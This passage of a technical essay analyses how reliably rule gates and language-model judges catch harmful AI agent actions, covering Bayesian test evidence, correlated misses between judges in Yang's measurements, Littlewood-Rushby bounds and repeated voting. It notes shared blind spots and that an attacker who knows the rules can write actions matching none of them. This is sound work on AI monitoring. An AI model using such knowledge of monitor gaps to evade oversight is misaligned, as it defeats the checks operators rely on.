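| 1 in 1,000 | 95.3% | over 99.99% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 57.4% | 95.3% | 1 in 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 1 in 203,000 |

If a fault affects only one demand in 100,000, then 3,000 tests without a failure provide almost no evidence that it is absent. Such a fault does little damage under the tested profile, as the last column shows, but it matters much more if an attacker chooses the inputs.

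A gate with no faults has a miss rate of zero under every operational profile, including an attacker's. A claim that a gate has no faults is therefore more useful than a claim that its miss rate is low, but random tests without a failure are evidence only against faults that the tested profile would often trigger.

#### Doubts about the oracle

The calculation also assumes that the oracle would detect a failure. If the payment gate ignores currencies, an oracle that applies the same rule would approve the payment in Kuwaiti dinars every time. Suppose the oracle has a 5% chance of sharing a fault in the gate. A faulty gate then passes the 3,000 tests with probability 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.050, or 9.7%, and the probability of no fault rises only to 91%. More tests cannot raise that probability above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 · 0.05), or 95.2%.

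#### Where the prior comes from

The starting value of 50% also needs a justification. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for judging a development method by its record. If all n earlier products succeeded and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the next one has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. Ten faultless gates would give 11/12, or about 92%. But an assessor can't observe that a gate is faultless, only that no one has found a fault yet, and a new gate may be harder to write than the old ones.

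Proofs and careful development are the natural evidence for such a prior. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice supports a probability of perfection rather than a particular failure rate. They also complained that nobody records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, although such a record would help put a number on the prior.

### Conservative claims from a partial prior

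Since q is hard to know, an assessor can use whichever value gives the worst result. With a 50% prior for no fault and 3,000 failure-free demands, the chance of failure on the next demand is highest, at about 1 in 11,000, when q is about 1 in 2,350. Spreading the other 50% over several values of q can't give a worse result than the worst single value, so this limit holds for every prior that gives 50% to "no fault".

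The chance of surviving another 3,000 demands is lowest at a different value of q, about 1 in 3,400. It is still 83% there, well above the 50% from the prior that treated all failure probabilities as equally likely. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for the possibility that the gate has no fault.

Bishop and colleagues developed a more general method of this kind for experts who can't describe a whole distribution. The expert makes a single statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000". The most pessimistic belief that fits puts the 99% at exactly 1 in 2,000 and the remaining 1% at certain failure. If x is the doubt and y the claimed limit, the chance of failure on the next demand is then

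x + y − x · y

which is 1.05% here. The doubt accounts for nearly all of it. An expert who wants to use 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, and argues from a claim of 1 in 10,000, has to be 99.91% sure of that claim.

A short test helps a lot because it rules out a program that always fails. After 50 failure-free demands, the worst-case probability of failure falls from 1.05% to about 0.057%, or 1 in 1,745. But even a million failure-free demands can't bring it below the 1 in 2,000 in the expert's statement, because the most pessimistic belief assigns no probability to lower values.

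#### A gap in the long-test formula

Bishop and colleagues remove that floor by letting the expert add a probability that the program has no fault. They still place all the expert's belief in small but non-zero failure probabilities at exactly y. They present the result as the worst case, but it isn't the worst case for long tests.

Suppose the expert gives 50% to no fault, 49% to a failure probability above zero and up to 1 in 2,000, and 1% to anything higher. After 30,000 failure-free demands, the formula puts the chance of failure on the next demand at about 1 in 7 billion. This is so low because the formula places the whole 49% at 1 in 2,000, and a program that failed that often would almost certainly have failed by then. The expert's statement equally allows the 49% to be placed at 1 in 25,000, and a program with that failure probability could easily have passed. The chance of failure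 on the next demand would then be about 1 in 110,000, roughly 60,000 times higher.

The error appears in this example once the test exceeds about 2,600 demands. Choosing the worst value of q for the actual length of the test avoids this error. For a 50% prior, the resulting limit is roughly 0.28 divided by the number of failure-free demands.

The same problem affects their conclusion that enough failure-free demands bring the expert close to certainty that there is no fault. The conclusion holds for any prior that is fixed in advance and gives "no fault" some probability. But an assessor who says nothing about how rare a failure could be cannot conservatively claim more than the original 50% probability of no fault, however many demands succeed, because there could always be a fault that the test would hardly ever trigger.

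#### Other objections

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts are poor at estimating very small probabilities, so a second statement about an even lower failure probability may not be reliable. They think an expert can more comfortably say that a simple, formally verified program has some chance of being completely correct.

A belief that is pessimistic for one question may not be pessimistic for another. An operator who wants the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands can't get it by multiplying the conservative figure for one demand. The operator has to work out the worst belief again for the new question, as the two values of q above illustrate. Like every method in this family, the method also assumes a perfect oracle and a test that matches the operational profile.

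### After a failure and a repair

After one genuine failure, the probability that the tested version is free of faults is zero. Programmers then repair the fault, and the assessor has to decide how much of the earlier evidence counts for the repaired version.

In the discussions about the reactor software, one proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, although its supporters considered it cautious because it gave no credit for the demands the program had handled correctly. An early failure is evidence of poor quality, and starting again ignores that evidence. Even an unrepaired program would eventually pass if its owner could repeat the test without limit.

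They calculate how long the next test should be, starting from the prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. The first requirement in the table is 99% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The second is an 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands. Without any failures, 4,602 demands satisfy either one. (The Bayesian calculation needs one demand fewer than the usual confidence bound.)

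| First failure on demand | Further failure-free demands for 99% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | Further failure-free demands for an 82% chance of surviving 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,648 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

Under the first requirement, a late failure makes the next test shorter than the original, whereas under the second the next test is always longer. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second because an operator wants to know how the system will perform, and 99% confidence in a bound doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% could be.

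The numbers in both columns are calculated without assuming that the repair reduced the failure probability. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that the repaired fault may have contributed almost nothing to that probability. They also admit that their rules aren't cautious enough about the risk that a repair can introduce a new fault far worse than the old one, which they know of no easy way to model.

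Programmers can sometimes do better than these rules when the gate is readable. If a 32-bit integer caused the failure, they can identify every payment it affected, prove that the new version handles those payments correctly, and compare both versions on all others. They can't do this for a learned classifier, because retraining it to correct one mistake may change its verdict on any other input.

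### After a change to the program

The same loss of evidence follows any other change, including a new rule or an updated software library.

An assessor can carry some of the confidence in the old version over to the new one by estimating the chance that the change introduced a fault. Suppose the old gate had a 95.3% probability of having no fault, and the change has a 10% chance of adding one. Before further testing, the new version's probability of having no fault is 0.953 · 0.9, or about 86%. Another 3,000 failure-free demands would raise this to 99% if a faulty version fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but would leave it at about 86% if a faulty version fails on 1 in 100,000.

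Engineers outside software often build trust by making small improvements to a proven design. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that this works only if the interactions between the parts are simple and well understood. In some large programs, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

The evidence about misses still holds, though, if the new version of a gate blocks everything the old one blocked, because it can't miss a harmful action that the old one stopped. Adding a forbid rule to a set of Cedar rules meets this condition. It can still add false alarms, so the operator has to test harmless actions again. Removing a forbid rule or adding a permit rule can create new misses, so the old result holds only if a solver rules them out.

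When no such argument is available, the operator can run the stored demands through the new version. If the programmers used those demands when making the change, the operator needs a fresh random sample.

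## Using a gate and a detector together

People usually justify making every action pass both a rule gate and a language-model judge by multiplying the two miss rates. Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of harmful actions and his Claude Opus judge missed 10.5%, so by this reasoning the two together should miss 13.4% of 10.5%, or about 1.4%.

This is correct only if the two checks' errors are independent, meaning that the judge misses the same share of the actions the gate lets through as of those the gate stops. Without independence, the only general guarantee is much weaker. In *SAGE*, a proposed design for guarding generative AI, Eslamimehr (2026) points out that a stack's joint miss rate can't exceed the lowest miss rate of any check in it. For this pair, the joint rate could therefore be anything from zero to 10.5%.

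A second check also adds false alarms, because a harmless action has to pass both. In one of Yang's comparisons, the rules and a DeepSeek judge each stopped 17 of 246 harmless actions. Both stopped six of the same actions, so together they stopped 28, which raised the false-alarm rate from 6.9% to 11.4%.

### Inputs that are hard for both checks

Write m_G(x) and m_D(x) for the probabilities that the gate and the detector let the harmful input x through. If they run separately, both let x through with probability m_G(x) · m_D(x). Averaging over the operational profile gives

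joint miss rate = Σ p(x) · m_G(x) · m_D(x) = M_G · M_D + Cov(m_G, m_D)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that one check tends to miss are also the ones that the other tends to miss. Suppose two checks face 1,000 harmful actions, of which 100 are hard to recognise, and their errors are independent within each group:

| | Actions | Each check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 45 (5%) | 2.25 |
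| Hard | 100 | 55 (55%) | 30.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 32.5 (3.25%) |

When the first check misses an action, the probability that the action is a hard one rises from 10% to 55%. The second check's chance of missing it then rises from 10% to 32.5%, even if the two checks share no code or training data. The probability that both miss is therefore 3.25%, more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

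Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published this explanation in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs such a team might write. If θ(x) is the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on input x, the probability that two programs both fail is the average of θ(x)². This equals the square of the average of θ(x) plus the variance of θ(x), so any variation in difficulty between inputs makes separately written programs fail together more often than the multiplication predicts.

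Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later allowed the two teams to use different methods, so different inputs may be hard for each program. The variance in the formula above then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. For example, suppose half of all harmful actions are encoded commands, of which a rule gate misses 19% and a judge misses 1%. The other half are known commands buried in long harmless text, and the rates are reversed. Each check still misses 10% overall, but only 0.19% of harmful actions get past both.

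John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on the same million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) concludes from such experiments that if two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, that doesn't justify claiming one failure in a million for the pair. It adds that a second version can still help considerably on average, but that the experiments can't be used to estimate how much it helps in a particular system.

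*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says there is no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, and compares the problem to demonstrating very high reliability by testing. If two checks each miss 1% of harmful inputs, showing that both miss the same input less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmful inputs without a joint miss. A tester who has run that many has measured the joint miss rate directly and no longer needs to estimate it by multiplying the individual rates. Smaller tests can still reveal strong dependence or support modest confidence that it is absent.

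### Yang's measurements of a stack

A deterministic gate makes the joint miss rate easier to measure because m_G(x) is always 0 or 1. The joint miss rate is then the gate's miss rate multiplied by the detector's miss rate on the inputs the gate missed, so a tester needs to run the detector only on those inputs.

Yang's rule layer missed 75 of 560 harmful actions. Opus missed 7 of those 75 (9%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 9 (12%), close to the 10.5% that each missed overall. For the rules and his four language-model judges, the table gives the number of harmful actions that each pair missed together, with a "review" verdict counted as a catch:

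| Pair | Missed together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 7.9 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7.9 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 12.7 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 6.2 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 10.0 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 | 1.4 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. They missed 5.2% in common, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules and Opus missed 1.3% in common. GPT-5.5 missed only eight actions, and Haiku also missed six of those.

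This recent preprint has a single author, and the rules and all three collections of actions come from his own project. The verdicts, analysis scripts and two of the collections are public, but he shares the cloud collection only on request.

#### Equivalent layers

Yang also converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers, which is the number of independent, equally good checks that would produce it. If g is the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates, the number is

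ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, which gives 1.3 layers, so the second judge adds about a third as much as an independent check would. The rules and Opus together give 2.1 layers. If reviews count as misses, any two judges give 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with any one judge give 1.9 to 2.1.

The number can be above 1 even when the checks' errors overlap completely. GPT-5.5 and Haiku have such different miss rates that complete overlap would give a minimum of 1.31, so their actual value of 1.40 is worse than it looks. Yang reports the minimum next to every result.

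Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the other four gave about 1.3 layers, no better than two Claude judges. When reviews count as misses, the four main judges all missed the same 19 harmful actions. If their misses were independent, multiplying their miss rates would give an expected 0.16 such actions. The rules stopped 17 of the 19.

#### What a check adds to a stack

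A check's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to a combination of checks. Yang tried an extra set of rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. Combined with any three of the judges, the improved rules still missed the same actions as the old ones. On the cloud collection, all four judges already caught every action that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, caught two or three that a given set of three judges had missed.

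Operators should therefore test a proposed check on the harmful actions that the existing stack misses. There are few of these, so the result will be imprecise, but the check's accuracy on harmful actions that the stack already catches does not measure how much it would reduce the joint miss rate.

#### Whether the rules and judges are independent

Seven actions got past both the rules and Opus, a joint miss rate of 1.3% with an exact 95% interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%. The true rate could therefore be nearly twice the rate expected if their misses were independent.

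Yang tested for independence with the odds ratio, which compares a judge's odds of missing an action that the rules missed with its odds of missing one that the rules stopped. A value of 1 means no association. He would accept independence if the 90% interval lay between 0.5 and 2. When reviews were counted as catches, none of the four pairs of rules and judge met this criterion. The interval was 0.37 to 1.79 for Opus and 0.31 to 10.02 for GPT-5.5. For three of the pairs, the sample was too small for the pair to pass even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1.

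A second criterion required a correlation below 0.3. All four pairs met it, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, which had an odds ratio above 8. He therefore rejected this criterion as too weak. He had chosen both criteria after seeing results from an older set of verdicts but before collecting the new ones.

The study didn't find dependence between the rules and the judges, but it didn't establish independence either. The evidence that two judges share many errors is much stronger, though Yang couldn't determine why they do. Hard actions accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted reviews. The rest may come from something the models have in common, or from difficulty that his measure didn't capture.

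#### Unfamiliar actions

The rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful actions in the cloud collection, so it can stop only about half of the harmful actions a judge misses there, even if their errors are independent. With reviews counted as misses, the rules and Haiku together missed 7 of the 87 harmful cloud actions (8%). On the project's own benchmark, the rules combined with any one judge missed none of the 129 harmful actions.

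This also affects the choice between adding rules and adding another judge. In the largest collection, the rules with one judge did significantly better than two judges in all 12 comparisons, with reviews counted as misses. In the cloud collection, they did better in only one of 12.

The rules and judges were also less independent on the shell commands from RedCode-Exec, where the rules missed 431 of 558 and the judges also missed most of them. On a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and two judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. In Yang's own collections, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.86 and 1.10.

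#### Reviews, model versions and attackers

The apparent value of some judges depends on whether sending an action to a human for review counts as catching it. If it does, the three Claude judges together missed 26 harmful actions. Adding GPT-5.5 reduced that to 5, so it seemed to catch 21 more. It blocked only 13 of these and sent the other eight to a human, so those eight would go through if no human reviewed them.

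The result for the rules and Opus also mixes two models, Claude Opus 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8. Yang had planned to use only the more common version's answers, but that would have left him with 279 harmful actions, so he dropped the plan and analysed the two versions separately as well. The rules and the judge counted as 1.8 layers with the newer model and 2.3 with the older one. He later repeated the tests with fixed versions of all three Claude judges. Their individual miss rates changed a lot, but two judges still shared many errors, and the rules and a judge still shared few. Nobody recorded the version of GPT-5.5, so that part can't be repeated.

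None of the tests included an attacker who adapts to the checks. Somebody who knows the rules can write a harmful action that matches none of them, and the joint miss rate for such actions is the judge's miss rate. Yang cites a study in which the attacker did adapt. It tested seven defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. The defences' errors were correlated in all 15 pairs the study could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. On the same scale, the correlation is 0.43 between Haiku and Opus and −0.02 between the rules and Opus. But all seven defences depended on the same language model, so the study doesn't show what an adaptive attacker would do to a stack of rules and judges.

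### A gate that may have no fault

Littlewood and Rushby multiply two probabilities without assuming that the checks fail independently. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may have no faults. The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, which has a complex software system and a simple hard-wired backup.

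Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B the probability that B has a fault. The chance that both fail on a random demand is then at most p_A · p_B. The proof has four steps:

1. Both channels can fail on a demand only if A fails on it and B has a fault.
2. Nobody knows which demands a faulty B would fail on, so assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does.
3. If p_A is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the chance that A fails on the next demand. The fault is a property of B as a whole, not of that demand.
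4. The chance that A fails and B has a fault is therefore p_A · p_B.

Suppose a safety stack combines a detector and a gate. If the detector misses 10% of harmful inputs and there is a 1% probability that the gate has a fault, the chance that both miss a random harmful input is at most 0.1%.

The 1% has to be the probability that the gate has any fault, not the gate's miss rate. Proofs and failure-free tests can support a claim about that probability. If the gate is known to miss 1% of harmful inputs, the detector may miss all of those inputs too, so the joint miss rate could be as high as 1%.

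The 0.1% is also an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% probability that the gate has no fault and the joint miss rate is zero, and a 1% probability that the gate has a fault and the joint miss rate may be as high as 10%. An operator with one gate will be in one of these two situations. Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of the gate as a random draw from all the gates that the same development process might produce, of which 1% would have a fault.

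#### When the bound doesn't help

The bound is useless for a gate with known faults. Yang's rule layer certainly has some, so p_B is 1 and the bound equals the judge's miss rate.

An assessor also doesn't know p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about one may be linked to doubts about the other. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If they understood them well, the detector misses 5% and the gate has no fault. If they understood them badly, the detector misses 15% and the gate has a 2% chance of a fault. The averages are still 10% and 1%, but the average of the product is 0.15% (half of 15% · 2%), rather than the 0.1% given by multiplying the averages.

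Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that something common to both channels makes them fail together. They argue that the difficulty of particular demands isn't a reason for such doubts, because a fault in B is a property of the whole channel. The doubts must come from something the channels share, such as a coordinating mechanism or an interpretation of the requirements. Assuming that both channels always fail if such a problem exists, the bound becomes

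C + (1 − C) · p_A · p_B

where p_A and p_B are now the assessor's average values if there is no such problem. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with 1 in 1,000 for both. British nuclear assessors don't accept claims below 1 in 100,000 for common causes, so the chapter uses that value for C. The result is 1.1 in 100,000, almost all of it from C.

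C is probably much larger for a safety check, because people disagree far more about what counts as a harmful action than about when a reactor should shut down. If C is 1%, the bound in the example rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

#### When the specification omits the harm

The bound holds only if "no fault" means that the gate stops every harmful input. A proof that the gate meets its specification isn't enough, because the specification may be wrong. For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby use the word "perfection" instead of "correctness".

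The payment gate that ignored currencies met its specification exactly. For the payment in Kuwaiti dinars, the stack consists of the detector alone.

Most gates cover only certain kinds of harm, and the bound then applies only to those. Suppose 20% of harmful actions are of kinds that the gate's specification doesn't mention, and the detector misses 10% of these and 10% of the rest. The joint miss rate is then at most

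0.2 · 10% + 0.8 · 0.1% = 2.1%

The uncovered actions account for nearly all of the total. Lowering the probability of a fault from 1% to 0.1% would barely change it, whereas extending the specification to cover half of them would roughly halve it.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes requirements as the weak point in aviation, as Daniels and Tudor do. It reports that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements.

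### Repeated votes by one detector

An operator who has only one detector can run it several times on each action and combine the verdicts. If an action has to pass all r runs, and the runs are independent, the miss rate is the average of m(x)^r. A majority vote is less strict. With three runs, an input gets past a majority with probability

3 · m(x)² − 2 · m(x)³

which is lower than m(x) only if m(x) is below one half. The effect of voting therefore depends on how m(x) varies between inputs, as these four detectors with the same miss rate of 5% show:

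| Detector | One run | Majority of three runs | Must pass all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harmful input passes 5% of the time | 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 12% of inputs pass about 42% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 4% of inputs always pass, and another 10% pass one time in ten | 5% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 5% of inputs always pass, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the third row, even a thousand runs can't bring the miss rate below 4%, because some harmful inputs pass on every run. Requiring a pass on every run also produces more false alarms. If the detector stops a harmless action on 2% of runs, that action would fail at least one of three runs 5.9% of the time.

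Two runs per input are enough to estimate how much a second vote would lower the miss rate. If the two verdicts disagree on a share D of harmful inputs, allowing an input only when both runs pass it lowers the miss rate from M to M − D/2. Weng and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 0.7% for Haiku. At that rate, a second run would lower Haiku's miss rate on Yang's harmful actions from 10.5% to about 10.2%. Adding Opus lowered it to 5.2%, and adding the rules lowered it to 1.6%.

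#### The voting experiments

Watts and Sokol tested voting with retries. A chatbot writes an answer, and n runs of a checker vote on it. If at least k approve, the user receives the answer. Otherwise the chatbot writes a new one. With six runs and four required approvals, the share of answers that revealed the password fell from 22% (11 of 50) to 3.2%. On a mathematics problem where somebody insisted on a wrong solution, the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6%.

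An answer with approval rate a survives the vote with probability

P(at least k of n approve) = Σ C(n, i) · a^i · (1 − a)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

They prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the operator spends more on checking, provided some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. Extrapolating from each answer's approval rate, they estimate that reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked answer on the mathematics problem and 160 times as much on the password task.

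The data can't support a claim that strong. The condition held for the answers Watts and Sokol sampled, but the password sample included only 11 unsafe ones. Even if none of 11 randomly drawn unsafe answers fools the checker almost every time, up to 24% of all unsafe answers could still do so, at 95% confidence. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. They tested only one attack prompt and two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

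If the condition fails, stricter voting can make the accepted answers less safe. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe and the checker approves them on every run, while it approves each safe answer 95% of the time. If an answer must be approved on all 20 runs, every unsafe answer is accepted but only 36% of the safe ones are. The share of unsafe answers among those accepted rises from 1% to 2.7%.

#### Floors from common causes

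Two models from 2026 describe the limit that shared blind spots put on repeated checks. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, consider a coding agent that tries to repair its own mistakes. The same model makes every attempt, so the attempts share its blind spots. If one attempt fails with probability p, the chance that all R attempts fail is

ρ · p + (1 − ρ) · p^R

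where ρ is the probability that all attempts share the same outcome. The same formula can describe repeated votes. With a miss rate of 10% and ρ = 0.3, three votes give 3.07%, and no number of votes gives less than 3%.

Eslamimehr's model covers stacks of different detectors. With probability γ, a common cause affects all of them, and in the worst case they all miss. Otherwise their errors are independent. If ε_j is the miss rate of detector j when there is no common cause, the joint miss rate is at most

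γ + (1 − γ) · ε_1 · ε_2 · … · ε_n

With γ = 1% and detectors that otherwise each miss 10%, this is 1.99% for two detectors, 1.10% for three and 1.01% for four. Under this model, an operator who needs a guarantee below 1% can get it only by reducing γ, not by adding or improving detectors.

Both are models, so ρ and γ have to come from tests of the actual stack. Eslamimehr recommends reducing γ by using detectors that differ in vendor, training data and kind of input. Yang's DeepSeek results suggest that changing the vendor alone helps little when every detector is a general-purpose chat model with the same prompt.
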